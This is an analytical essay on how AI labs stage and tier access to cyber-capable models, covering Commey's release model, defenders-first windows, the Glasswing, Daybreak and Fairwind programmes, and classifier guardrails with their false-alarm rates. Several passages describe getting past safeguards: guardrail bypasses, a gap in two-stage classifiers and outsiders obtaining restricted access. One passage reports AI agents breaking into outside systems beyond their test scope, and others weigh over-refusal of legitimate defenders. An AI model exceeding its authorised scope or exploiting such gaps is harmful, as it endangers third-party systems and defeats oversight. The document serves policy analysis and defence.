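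### Who gains access time under restriction

Commey assumes that a group without a substitute has the same chance of getting one in every period. At a rate of λ per year, the average wait is 1/λ years. The paper's illustrative rates are 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for distributed defenders.

The next step is to add up the time each group spends with the capability, giving less weight to later years. Commey uses a discount rate, ρ, of 0.35, so a year from now counts about 70% as much as today. Someone with access from the first day onwards has 1/ρ, or 2.86, discounted years. Someone who waits T years has that amount multiplied by e^(−ρT). Averaging over all possible waits gives:

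Discounted access time = (1/ρ) × λ/(λ + ρ)

Under restriction, a group's access time increases with λ, the rate at which it finds substitutes. Sophisticated adversaries therefore have more access time than defenders if and only if they find substitutes faster. Commey calls this access inversion. Immediate release would remove the difference because everyone would have access from the start.

| Group | Rate per year | Average wait for a substitute | Discounted access time under restriction | What immediate release adds |
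|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversaries | 0.95 | 1.05 years | 2.09 years | 0.77 years |
| Distributed defenders | 0.70 | 1.43 years | 1.90 years | 0.95 years |
| Opportunistic adversaries | Close to 0 | Very long | Close to 0 | Almost 2.86 years |

At these rates, restriction delays defenders longer on average than it delays sophisticated adversaries, though a defender would get a substitute first in about 42% of cases. The last row matters more for policy, because release adds far more access time for opportunistic adversaries than for anyone else.

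A lab may care more about a particular date, such as a year from now. Release adds q × e^(−λt) to a group's expected capability at a date t years away, where q is how useful the model is to the group and e^(−λt) is the chance that the group would still lack a substitute by then. If the model is equally useful to everyone, release adds most to whoever is slowest to find a substitute.

Restricted access doesn't always delay defenders more than adversaries. Commey gives an example in which defenders find substitutes quickly (a rate of 1.5) and adversaries slowly (0.2). Release then adds 3.7 times as much capability to adversaries as to defenders after one year. In another example, adversaries find substitutes four times as fast as defenders, but the model is five times as useful to adversaries, so release still adds slightly more to their capability.

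### When broad release beats control

Commey then compares controlled access, where the lab permanently hosts the model or limits who can use it, with broad release, where the lab publishes the weights. In the simplest version of Commey's model, harm increases in proportion to the adversaries' capability and decreases in proportion to the defenders'.

The threshold between the two policies is easiest to follow in a rearranged form. Let H be the total discounted harm that sophisticated adversaries would do with the model from the first day. Broad release allows all of it. Controlled access prevents only the harm they would have done before finding a substitute:

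Harm prevented by control = H × ρ/(λ + ρ)

At the illustrative rate of 0.95, control prevents 27% of H. If adversaries needed only three months on average, it would prevent 8%.

Let G be the net value of everything else that changes with release. It includes the extra protection from defenders and other benefits such as privacy and competition, minus the extra opportunistic misuse and any lasting loss from weights that nobody can recall. Release is better when G is greater than the harm that control prevents. That harm shrinks as adversaries get faster, while G stays the same, so there is at most one rate at which the answer changes:

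Threshold rate = ρ × (H − G)/G

If G is worth 20% of H, the threshold is 1.4 per year, so release is better only if sophisticated adversaries could find a substitute within about 8.6 months on average. If G is worth half of H, release is better even if they need nearly three years. Regardless of how long they need, control is better if G is negative and release is better if G exceeds H.

A lab can't determine from either result which policy is best for society. Access inversion compares how long two groups wait, without counting what they do with the model or what opportunistic adversaries would do. The threshold counts these only through G, and nobody has good estimates of G. Two models could be equally easy to replace and still need opposite policies because casual misuse would be much more common with one of them.

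The R Street Institute assumes that attackers as a group will obtain capable models anyway, and concludes that selective access mostly hurts the defenders whom the lab leaves out. This concern is reasonable for well-funded attackers, but it justifies open access only if the gain to those defenders is greater than the harm from people who would never have found a substitute for the model.

Commey applies the same reasoning to a state that already has an equivalent model. Restricting access then prevents none of the harm caused by that state and may deprive defenders of a useful tool. Restriction can still be the better policy if it prevents enough opportunistic misuse or lasting loss.

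### The chance that a window helps

A defenders-first window gives selected defenders a real head start only if they put protection in place before two other events: an adversary finding a substitute, and the public release. Commey calculates the chance of this as:

Chance of success = μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

Here μ is the rate at which selected defenders deploy protection, λ is the rate at which adversaries find substitutes, and τ is the length of the window in years. The first part is the chance that defenders deploy protection before adversaries find substitutes if the window never ends. The second part is the chance that at least one side finishes before the window ends.

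Commey's illustrative μ is 2.5, which means an average of 146 days from getting the model to having working protection. Nobody has measured this delay, but the figure is plausible. Before Project Glasswing began, the firms in Mosk's study typically took about 109 days to fix a reported flaw, and their users then had to install the fix.

| Defenders' average deployment time | Adversaries' average time to a substitute | Window | Chance of success |
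|---|---|---|---|
| 146 days | 384 days | 63 days | 0.33 |
| 146 days | 384 days | 168 days | 0.58 |
| 146 days | 384 days | 336 days | 0.69 |
| 146 days | 384 days | No end | 0.72 |
| 73 days | 384 days | 168 days | 0.79 |
| 2 years | 3 months | 1 year | 0.11 |

The 168-day window that Landolt and colleagues recommended for Mythos Preview succeeds a little more than half the time at these rates. Doubling the window raises the chance of success to 0.69, and doubling the speed of deployment instead raises it to 0.79. A lab that can pay for testing or help maintainers ship fixes may therefore gain more by doing so than by making everyone else wait longer.

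The last row is Commey's example of slow defenders and fast adversaries. The one-year window almost always fails, and even an endless one would succeed only one time in nine. If a window's only benefit is the head start and delay always does some harm, the best window length shrinks towards zero as adversaries get faster.

The formula overestimates the chance of success for short windows. It assumes a constant deployment rate, so about 5% of defenders would have protection in place within the first week, but organisations have to approve a tool before they use it. If approval takes 30 days and deployment then proceeds at the same rate, the chance of success falls from 0.33 to 0.18 for the 63-day window and from 0.58 to 0.49 for the 168-day window.

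It also describes one representative deployment, so a success probability of 0.58 doesn't mean that 58% of exposed systems are safe. Many may belong to organisations outside the selected group. Although λ includes leaks in general, it doesn't increase with the number of recipients, and each additional organisation with access is another place the model could leak from.

### Comparing four policies

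Commey's full comparison covers four policies:

- Controlled access, with no public release of the weights.
- A defenders-first window of up to two years, followed by the release of open weights with safeguards.
- Immediate release of open weights with safeguards.
- Immediate release of open weights with minimal restrictions.

In this version, a large capability gap does disproportionately more harm than a small one. With the illustrative inputs, the best policy is a window of 1.72 years, which has a welfare score of −1.067. Safeguarded open weights score −1.112, controlled access −1.459 and minimally restricted weights −1.955. The best window is close to the two-year limit that Commey imposed, and Commey warns against treating 1.72 years as a recommendation.

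These scores depend heavily on benefits that have little to do with security. Commey's formulas give almost the same discounted harm for controlled access (1.69) and safeguarded open weights (1.70). Open weights lose 0.38 because nobody can recall them, but gain 0.74 from a higher flow of general benefits, such as competition, privacy and local control. If all four policies had the same general benefits, controlled access would come first. Someone who accepts Commey's assumptions about attackers and defenders could therefore still reject the ranking.

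Because the inputs are so uncertain, Commey repeated the comparison for 2,048 combinations of thirteen inputs, spread evenly across chosen ranges. Safeguarded open weights came out best most often, in 43.6% of the combinations, followed by the defenders-first window (31.3%), controlled access (18.3%), and open weights with minimal restrictions (6.8%).

The best policy depends mostly on a few inputs. The next table divides the range of each of four inputs into quarters and gives the share of points in each quarter at which controlled access was best.

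| Input | Lowest quarter of the range | Highest quarter of the range |
|---|---|---|
| Speed at which sophisticated adversaries find substitutes, relative to defenders | 25.3% | 12.9% |
| Opportunistic misuse | 2.5% | 38.2% |
| General benefits of wider access | 31.5% | 6.5% |
| One-time losses from controlled systems, such as a compromise of the provider | 25.8% | 12.7% |

Controlled access does worse when adversaries find substitutes quickly, as the threshold result implies. But the amount of opportunistic misuse and the general benefits of access each make a much larger difference, so a review limited to how fast states and criminal groups could catch up would omit the most influential inputs.

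Each share is the fraction of points at which a policy was best, not the probability that the policy is right. The points cover the ranges evenly, so treating the shares as a forecast would assume that every combination is equally likely. Commey also chose the ranges to illustrate competing mechanisms and didn't estimate them from data. Controlled access was best at 7.7% of points with narrower ranges and at 32.3% with wider ones, close to the 33.4% for safeguarded open weights. The share for minimally restricted weights rose from 0.5% with the narrower ranges to 10.6% with the wider ones.

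The window's lead was also negligible at some points. It was the best policy at 642 points, but at 118 of them it led the next-best policy by less than 0.01 welfare units, compared with a median lead of 0.227 over all the points. In some near ties, the best window lasts only a few days, which is hardly different from immediate release.

Commey also kept several assumptions fixed. General benefits always increase with openness, except at the very edge of the widest ranges, where the differences disappear. Controlled access always reaches far fewer defenders than open weights, with a reach of 0.18 against 1.00. This is a serious limitation for a lab such as Anthropic or OpenAI, because none of the four policies separately represents a hosted service with guardrails that anyone can buy. Commey's controlled access includes hosting, but a reach of 0.18 fits a small vetted programme much better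 than a service on general sale.

### Commey's model beside the release game

Commey finds that a defenders-first window can be the best policy, as do Landolt and colleagues, but the two studies leave out different parts of the problem.

| | Landolt and colleagues | Commey |
|---|---|---|
| Adversaries during the window | Keep the previous model until the window ends | May find a substitute at any time |
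| Who is involved | One adversary and one defender | Sophisticated and opportunistic adversaries, selected defenders and distributed defenders |
| How capability becomes harm or protection | Separate steps for finding flaws, writing exploits, and writing, testing and installing patches | A single capability gap, which changes when a group gains access or deploys protection |
| How each side responds | Each chooses its best action every week | Rates of substitution and deployment are fixed |
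| What follows the window | Both sides have the new model, in no particular form | Safeguarded open weights |
| Whose interests count | The lab's, including defenders' losses and its own cost of delay | Society's, including general benefits and lasting losses |

The release game is better suited to studying how a small lead reduces attacks, because it follows each flaw from discovery to patch. But it assumes the adversary can't get the new model early. At Commey's illustrative rate, a sophisticated adversary has a 35% chance of finding a substitute within 168 days, before the recommended window closes. This possibility makes the later weeks of a window worth less than they are in the game, which is a reason to shorten it.

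Slow deployment by defenders is a reason to lengthen the restricted-access period. Landolt and colleagues assume the defender can use the new model at full strength from the first round, while Commey's selected defenders need 146 days on average before they have any protection. Finding out which delay has the larger effect would require a version of the release game that includes both.

The two papers also differ on how delay affects a lab. In the release game, every week of waiting is a loss, so the lab is tempted to release too early. Commey points out that controlled access can also make money by protecting subscription revenue and keeping customers dependent on the provider, so a lab might keep a model restricted for longer than security justifies. A lab can also be too inclined toward open release if it weakens a competitor while other people suffer the harm from misuse.

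Neither model distinguishes between the organisations that receive early access. Commey gives all selected defenders one reach and one deployment rate, and Landolt and colleagues model only one defender. A lab therefore can't use either model to decide whether giving early access to 50 large software firms or to 5,000 small maintainers would protect more people before the window closes.

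## Deciding who gets which version of the model

A lab that releases a model to defenders first has to decide which defenders get it and whether they all get it on the same terms. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, uses the term "differential access" for shaping who can use advanced AI cyber capabilities so that defenders gain an advantage over attackers. Its *Asymmetry by Design* sets out three approaches, which become stricter as the capability becomes more dangerous.

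| Approach | Who gets the capability | Risk level it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Promote access | Everyone, with active encouragement for defenders | Lower |
| Manage access | Defenders the lab has approved, with some taking priority | Medium |
| Deny by default | A select few defenders | Higher |

A lab can use three levels of access at once, each for a different version of one model. It might publish a version with strong guardrails, give a looser one to anyone who passes an identity check, and keep the loosest for a few dozen organisations.

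### From a list of defenders to a set of tiers

The lab should start its list of defenders by identifying the software where an attack would hurt the most people, and who can change that software's code. It should look at who has applied only after that, because the first organisations to apply are usually the ones with staff to write applications.

IAPS recommends considering both a defender's role and its maturity, meaning whether it could use the model safely and well. A hospital matters a great deal, but it can't rewrite the software in its scanners, so a model that finds flaws would give it a list of problems that only its suppliers can fix. The hospital gains more if the suppliers have the model or a security firm uses it on the hospital's behalf.

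Separate tiers make sense where one kind of work would help an attacker much more than another. For example, a working exploit helps anyone who has it, while analysing malware after a break-in mostly helps the victim. Penetration testing, in which a team attacks a system with the owner's permission, involves the same actions as a real attack, so the lab has to control who does the testing and what they test. Extra tiers match permissions to jobs more closely, but they also give the lab more applications to review and lead to more disputes about where one tier ends and the next begins.

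The lab then chooses what proof to require for each tier, and each kind guards against a different failure. An identity check ties an account to a real person or company, which deters people who depend on anonymity but doesn't show what a user intends to do. A hardware security key, a small device needed to log in, stops an outsider with a stolen password but not a member who willingly shares the account. A record of reported vulnerabilities is good evidence of skill and some evidence of honesty, though newcomers don't have one. A signed statement that the work is authorised mostly gives the lab grounds to cut off someone who lied.

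Finally, the lab decides what each tier unlocks and what stays barred for everyone. A list of forbidden techniques works badly, because defenders need most of the same techniques as attackers. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) points out that a user who asks the model to find vulnerabilities in "my code" might plan to patch the code or to attack it. A better test is whether the system's owner has agreed. OpenAI therefore bars even trusted users from unauthorised or destructive testing, stealing data, and creating or deploying malware. A model usually can't check the owner's permission, so the lab has to rely on the proof it collected at the start and on monitoring the account afterwards.

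### Project Glasswing and the invited group

Anthropic's initial policy for Mythos Preview was close to denial by default. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model went to 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They could use it to scan open-source code as well as their own. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits, which averages at most $2 million per organisation, and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Once the credits run out, participants pay $25 per million tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model reads and $125 per million that it writes.

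In June 2026 Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that the first group had too few members from power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware. Anthropic estimates that a major attack on most of the partners could affect more than 100 million people. Choosing partners by how many people an attack could affect is sensible for a short list, since repairing one product protects all its users. But it favours organisations whose importance is easy to see. A little-known software library used in a thousand products may matter just as much, even though nobody has counted the people who depend on it.

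The programme also reached some countries late. JPMorganChase had the model at launch, while British banks were still waiting later in April, when Anthropic promised to include them, as The Paypers reported in *Anthropic to extend Project Glasswing access to UK banks*. In June, the telecoms company BT became the first UK firm to join publicly, according to Hale (2026) in *BT becomes first UK firm to join Anthropic Project Glasswing*. British firms run much of the same commercial software as American ones, so they will have benefited from other people's fixes, but those fixes don't protect code that a bank wrote for itself.

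*Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (Reuters, in Claims Journal, 2026) reports that partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July. Anthropic's own scanning of open-source software found another 5,500 by October. More than 33,000 of the flaws have so far been rated critical or high severity. Anthropic surveyed only some partners, and expects the true impact to be at least five times higher.

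All of these figures count discoveries, and most come from members of a programme run by Anthropic. They don't show how many flaws were fixed. Anthropic knew of patches for about one in eight of the flaws that it had itself disclosed to open-source projects.

Mozilla's work under the programme, which Anthropic's *Defend at the pace threats now demand* presents as a showcase, is better evidence because Mozilla fixed the 271 Firefox vulnerabilities it found. It is also close to the best case, since Mozilla owns the code, employs people to fix it, and ships a browser that updates itself. Even so, OpenAI later reported that its newest security model had found at least 81 new flaws in Firefox, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*. Some of those may be in code that Mozilla has written since, but a single head start evidently doesn't remove all the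 flaws from even a well-maintained product.

### Trusted Access for Cyber and the identity check

OpenAI had launched its own programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, alongside its GPT-5.3-Codex model in February 2026, and committed $10 million in credits to security work. It loosened the limits on security work for users who verified their identity, rather than choosing organisations by importance. Researchers who needed an even more permissive model could ask to join an invitation-only group.

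In April OpenAI expanded its Trusted Access for Cyber program to "thousands of individuals and organizations" and added GPT-5.4-Cyber, a variant tuned for testing and vulnerability research, as CyberScoop's *OpenAI expands Trusted Access for Cyber program* reported. OpenAI also gave the variant to the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK's AI Security Institute so they could evaluate its capabilities and safeguards, according to its *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026).

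Tech Now's *OpenAI Daybreak* (2026) describes three levels of access to OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The standard model refused as usual. Verified defenders met fewer refusals when they sorted vulnerability reports, analysed malware or checked patches. GPT-5.5-Cyber had the fewest restrictions, but came with the strictest identity checks, close monitoring and a defined scope of use. Individuals who used the most permissive models had to switch on stronger account security by 1 June. Organisations could instead attest that their staff used a phishing-resistant login method.

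*OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (Axios, 2026) reported in August that many defenders were still complaining about high refusal rates from every leading lab's models. That month OpenAI reorganised its access levels under the name Daybreak. Daybreak Blue gives members GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose model, without the system-level guardrails that screen security requests. Daybreak Red adds models trained specially for security work, starting with GPT-5.6-Cyber. Both levels accept individuals as well as organisations. Members must verify their identity, accept monitoring and make legal attestations, and since 1 September individuals have also needed a hardware key.

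OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often each version completes advanced requests, such as developing a chain of exploits or getting past a login system.

| Version | Share of advanced requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol with public guardrails | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol through Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber through Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

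Daybreak Blue barely differs from the public version on this test, because OpenAI has trained Sol itself to refuse such requests. However, the test doesn't cover code review, malware analysis or incident response, which are the uses OpenAI recommends for Blue. Most members would learn more from a comparison of refusals in that everyday work, but OpenAI's announcement doesn't include one.

GPT-5.6-Cyber, the more permissive model, scored below Sol on a test of finding and reporting vulnerabilities. OpenAI thinks this is because it sometimes writes shorter, less detailed reports. A team that mainly writes reports for overworked maintainers may do better with Blue.

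### How the two designs have converged

By the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had each adopted parts of the other's approach. In June, Anthropic released one model under two names, Fable 5 with strict safeguards for the public and Mythos 5 with looser ones for approved users. On 6 October it merged Glasswing with its Cyber Verification Program, which had offered vetted security teams looser safeguards on less capable Claude models. People can apply to the merged programme, as they can at OpenAI. All three tiers include the same models, up to Mythos 5.1, but differ in the work that the safeguards allow.

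OpenAI became more selective about who gets its strongest cyber capabilities. Its launch post, *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), describes a public version that refuses advanced cyber requests and a plan to offer less restrictive safeguards later through Daybreak. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities. On 5 November OpenAI announced GPT-6 Cyber, which it offered first to a limited number of Daybreak Red customers. The company claims that this model beats Astra on most cyber tasks even when Astra doesn't refuse.

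OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* puts unusual weight on training the model to stay within the scope that a researcher sets. OpenAI had good reason to work on this, because its own agents had broken into outside systems during tests over the summer. Checking customers' identities would not prevent that, since an honest security firm can still lose control of an agent that goes beyond the system it has permission to test.

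Google also released Gemini 4 Argon to a restricted group first. When it announced the model on 30 September, only members of its Fairwind Program could use it. The programme has more than 650 organisations, and paying API customers and subscribers to Google's AI Ultra plan will get access next, according to ENTER.CO's *Gemini 4 Argon*. BOL News' *Google restricts new Gemini AI model over misuse risks* reports that Google set no date for general release and designed Argon to refuse requests that could help a cyberattack. Kovacs (2026), in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*, describes the version for vetted defenders as free of guardrails, so the refusals presumably apply to the version for everyone else.

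| Programme and tier | Who can join | Main conditions | What the tier offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense | Security teams, infrastructure operators, open-source maintainers, and researchers with a record of reported flaws | Verification specific to the tier | Incident response, malware analysis and similar work |
| Anthropic, Red Team | Organisations only | Verification specific to the tier | Also authorised penetration testing and red-teaming (simulated attacks) |
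| Anthropic, Specialized | A small group with authority to test systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Vetting by Anthropic together with the US government | The fewest restrictions |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Approved individuals and organisations | Identity check, monitoring, legal attestations, hardware keys for individuals | General-purpose models without system-level cyber guardrails |
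| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Approved individuals and organisations that do advanced research, exploit development or red-teaming | The same checks, with closer control of the work | Specially trained security models |
| Google, Fairwind | Governments, infrastructure operators, technology companies and other selected partners | Phishing-resistant login, and use only by internal security, incident-response or testing teams | Gemini 4 Argon before its public release |

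### Few recipients or many

The risk of a leak grows with the number of recipients. If each recipient independently had a 0.1% chance of leaking access during the window, the chance of at least one leak would be about 5% with 50 recipients, 18% with 200, 48% with 650 and 99% with 5,000. Nobody knows the real rate, and it will differ between a bank and a two-person consultancy. But a lab that admits thousands of recipients should plan for some accounts being used by people who shouldn't have access.

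How much a leak matters depends on what the account can do and how soon the lab notices. Because the models are hosted, a leak is typically a borrowed login, which the lab can shut off. Going by OpenAI's completion rates, someone who wants an exploit chain would get a great deal of help from a borrowed Red account but little from a Blue one. This is a strong argument for admitting many people to the cautious tiers and few to the permissive ones.

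A short list gives only limited protection, though. The outsiders who gained access to Mythos Preview on the day it was announced reportedly had help from an Anthropic contractor, so even a list with no outside partners might not have kept them out. In a large programme, identity checks and monitoring make reselling access harder, because a reseller has to send many strangers' requests through an account in a real person's name. They work less well against a state that can set up a plausible security company.

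A short access list disadvantages software that nobody on the list maintains. About 200 organisations had Mythos Preview in June, when Anthropic wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced capabilities. The first few dozen partners also scan open-source code, so they cover much more than their own products, but they have most reason to scan the code they use themselves.

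Intermediaries can extend a model's protection to more organizations without many more accounts. Under the scheme in OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026), approved security firms use the models on their customers' systems, but the customers don't get direct access. A regional hospital can benefit without running a security laboratory, as long as it can pay the firm.

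Money is an obstacle even for defenders whom the lab admits. OpenAI's search of the Linux kernel with GPT-6 Cyber cost $1.2 million and produced patches for 948 potential flaws, or nearly $1,300 each. A volunteer with a verified account and no credits can't work on that scale. Some volunteers may get help from *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, OpenAI's $1 billion commitment to subsidised access, training and support, announced in September. On its *Daybreak* page, the company invites local governments, infrastructure operators, community banks, nonprofits and open-source maintainers to register.

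The other shortage is of people. Writing in Lawfare when GPT-5.4-Cyber was current, the IAPS researchers who coined the term "differential access" criticized both labs for lacking a concrete plan to turn access into defensive capacity where it was most needed. OpenAI's Patch the Planet project, run with the security firm Trail of Bits, partly addresses this by supplying expert reviewers as well as a model. Across 65 open-source projects, it has raised 1,885 findings and produced 661 patches, 458 of which maintainers have accepted. That is about one accepted patch for every four findings, compared with Anthropic's one in eight, but the rates are not directly comparable because the two counts start at different stages and the projects in Patch the Planet had agreed to take part.

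A short list of approved users is also hard to justify for long. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) concludes that controlled access may slow the spread of offensive capabilities but is unlikely to last. The reasonable course is to give access first to the people who can repair widely used code, open a cautious tier to verified defenders soon afterwards, and keep only the most permissive tier small.

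### The complaint that labs pick winners

Security firms compete on what their products can find, so access to a better model is worth money to them. In June, Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* described organisations that had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for Mythos Preview. Firms can also advertise their admission, as the vendor Reclaim Security did when it announced on its website that Anthropic had accepted it into the Cyber Verification Program.

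The published partner lists give some support to the complaint that selective access makes it harder for smaller rivals to catch up. Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks are launch partners for Glasswing, were among the first organisations OpenAI named for Trusted Access, and are also Daybreak partners. But a lab that chose purely by the number of people it could protect would probably pick the same three firms.

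OpenAI replies that it doesn't consider it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", so it relies on verification. Its global affairs chief, Chris Lehane, argued that offering one widely available version and one permissive version would let local water utilities use advanced tools, according to Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product*. This argument is convincing for Daybreak Blue, which accepts applications from individuals as well as companies, but much less so for GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI has again given to a limited number of customers first.

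In June, Anthropic mainly replied that, as far as it knew, no developer had safeguards strong and precise enough for a general release, and that it would widen access as it built such safeguards. That justifies a short list, but it doesn't explain why one vendor is on the list and its competitor isn't.

Both companies also sell the access they are restricting, so their assurances of good faith aren't enough. Published criteria, reasons for each refusal and a way to appeal would do more to show that decisions are fair. Anthropic has suggested that an independent body might eventually take over such decisions. In *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt call for a federal programme. But a government would have its own disputes with developers. In April the US National Security Agency was testing Mythos while the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a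 supply-chain risk after a dispute over safeguards.

### Signs of a badly drawn tier

A tier for verified defenders benefits them little if they meet almost as many refusals in their own work as the public does. Some researchers say that the limits on Daybreak Blue leave them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the guardrails removed. OpenAI would need to know what those researchers were trying to do. Red may be too hard to join if they wanted to validate exploits, but if they were reviewing their own code, the problem is Blue's limits.

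When people who need one extra permission have to apply for all of them, the most permissive tier grows and the lab loses the benefit of keeping it small. Members can also keep their access after the original reason for it has ended. Anthropic describes its Specialized tier as a small group that tests things like power grids and flight systems, but it is moving every existing Glasswing member there. A company that joined to scan its own browser would then have permissions for much more dangerous work, unless Anthropic limits those permissions case by case.

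A lab should also look at who fails its checks. Anthropic's Red Team tier accepts only organisations. This excludes a freelance penetration tester with a valid contract, but an adversary with a registered shell company would meet this first condition. If most rejected applicants are small and legitimate, the checks are selecting for paperwork instead of legitimacy.

Members' use of the model can provide other signs. If findings pile up without patches, the lab may have given a discovery tool to people who can't repair the code, or who need reviewers more than a better model. If a five-person firm sends requests around the clock about dozens of unrelated companies' systems, it may have many clients, but the lab should find out whether anyone else is using the account.

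## Setting the guardrails on the public version

Most users never apply to an access programme, so what they can do with a model depends on the public version's guardrails. A lab wants those guardrails to stop attackers who have ordinary accounts without getting in the way of typical programmers. The hardest people to serve are the many defenders the lab hasn't vetted, because their requests often look like an attacker's.

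### From trained refusals to account bans

A hosted model usually has several layers of guardrails, and each works from different evidence.

The lab first trains the model to refuse harmful requests. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) divides security requests by risk. The model should help fully with low-risk work. If a user asks about complex exploitation techniques or large-scale scanning, it should give the most helpful answer it can without the risky details. It should refuse harmful actions against other people's systems, such as stealing data. However, the model can judge a request's risk only from the conversation.

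The next layer is a set of classifiers, separate automated systems that check requests and answers while the model works. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes cyber classifiers with two stages. A small detector called a probe screens all traffic by reading the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. The probe passes anything suspicious to a language model trained to judge such exchanges, and the two results together determine whether the conversation is blocked. OpenAI's monitor for GPT-5.3-Codex also has two stages, a fast check for anything related to security and a slower model that assesses the risk.

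Checking traffic in two stages saves money because the expensive check runs on only a small part of it. But the second stage can't catch what the first one misses. OpenAI set its fast check to catch at least 90% of security-related content, so up to 10% might never reach the slower model.

Account monitoring lets a lab gather evidence over time. Someone who asks one question about a login system could be its owner, but someone who asks about fifty login systems in one night probably doesn't own them all. OpenAI records strikes against each account, sends some cases to human reviewers, and can warn a user, restrict the account or ban it. Monitoring requires the lab to keep data. *Behold Mythos!*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports that Anthropic retains business customers' data for 30 days when they use Fable 5, Mythos 5 or later models of similar strength. Monitoring also often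 detects misuse too late to prevent the first harm.

When a classifier flags a request, the lab can block it or send it to a fallback model. In Anthropic's own apps, a flagged Fable 5 request goes automatically to the latest Claude Opus model, which was Opus 4.8 at launch, and the user is notified. Anthropic's API blocks flagged Fable 5 requests by default and gives the category of reason, but developers can turn on the fallback.

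### One model under two names

Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, released on 9 June 2026, have the same weights. Fable 5, the public version, has extra classifiers for cybersecurity, biology, chemistry, distillation and the development of frontier AI.

This design lets the lab sell the model's other abilities to everyone before its cyber abilities are safe to share. The lab can also change what a user may do without training another model.

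The risk is that the public service contains the full model, so anyone who gets round Fable 5's guardrails has Mythos 5. Mythos 5 wrote a working exploit in 88.4% of trials on a set of Firefox flaws, against 8.8% for Opus 4.8. If a lab releases only a weaker model, getting round the guardrails gives access only to that model. The safety of the public version therefore depends almost entirely on how well the classifiers hold.

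In the month before launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards. It also accepted more false alarms, and a senior product manager told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" (*Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*). Anthropic writes that it put robustness and coverage first to launch Fable 5 sooner, and would work on precision afterwards. In effect, people with innocent security questions were wrongly flagged more often so that everyone else could get the model earlier.

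### The safety margin

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains how the company decides what to block. It places requests on a spectrum from clearly benign to clearly harmful, with building a chain of exploits at the harmful end and searching for vulnerabilities in the ambiguous middle. Anthropic's classifiers block the harmful and ambiguous requests, along with some that are probably benign, which Anthropic calls the safety margin. The company made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

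Blocking requests that are probably harmless creates a safety margin, which is useful for two reasons. First, classifiers make mistakes, and with a margin, a harmful request that looks slightly safer than it is will still be blocked. Second, a trick that makes a request look a little more innocent may unlock only tasks in the margin, which are unlikely to do damage. Anthropic distinguishes these minor bypasses from narrow ones, which unlock a specific harmful task, and universal ones, which unlock a whole class of harmful tasks.

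How much the margin restricts users depends on what they use the model for. Safeguards activate in less than 5% of Fable 5 sessions on average, according to Anthropic's figure in Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*. That average includes people who use the model to write letters and spreadsheets. If security workers accounted for 2% of sessions and the classifiers interrupted every one of those sessions, they would add only two percentage points to the average. Anthropic could then truthfully report less than 5% even if Fable 5 were useless for security work.

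The public version's safeguards are meant to block the most advanced security work. In Anthropic's test on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can build exploits for known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts. The flag came after an average of 27 turns out of a possible 300, so the full model had often done some work before the block. Anthropic recommends that unvetted users who need to do dual-use security work apply for looser limits on Opus 4.8 instead.

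Anthropic also broadened Fable 5's safeguards after a reported bypass in June led to the model's temporary suspension. It added a classifier that flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often than before.

### Why most flagged requests are innocent

Even an accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose 1 request in 10,000 is malicious, and a classifier catches 99% of malicious requests but also flags 5% of the others. Out of 10,000 requests, it flags about 1 malicious request and 500 harmless ones on average, so only about 0.2% of flagged requests are malicious.

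| Malicious requests per 10,000 | Share of innocent requests flagged | Share of flagged requests that are malicious |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.2% |
| 1 | 0.5% | 1.9% |
| 1 | 0.05% | 16.5% |
| 100 | 5% | 16.7% |

Reducing false alarms or applying the classifier to a group in which attacks are more common changes these shares a great deal, while catching the last 1% of attacks would hardly change them.

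The 5% in this example is a share of requests, but Anthropic's figure is a share of sessions, which can each contain many requests. If every session had 20 requests and false alarms were independent, a 5% false-alarm rate per session would correspond to only about 0.26% per request. About 3.7% of flagged requests would then be malicious, which is far better than 0.2% but still means that about 26 out of 27 flags would be false alarms.

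A lab shouldn't ban anyone for a single flagged request. Sending the request to an older model is more proportionate, because it does little harm to an innocent user and doesn't require the lab to be sure the flag is correct.

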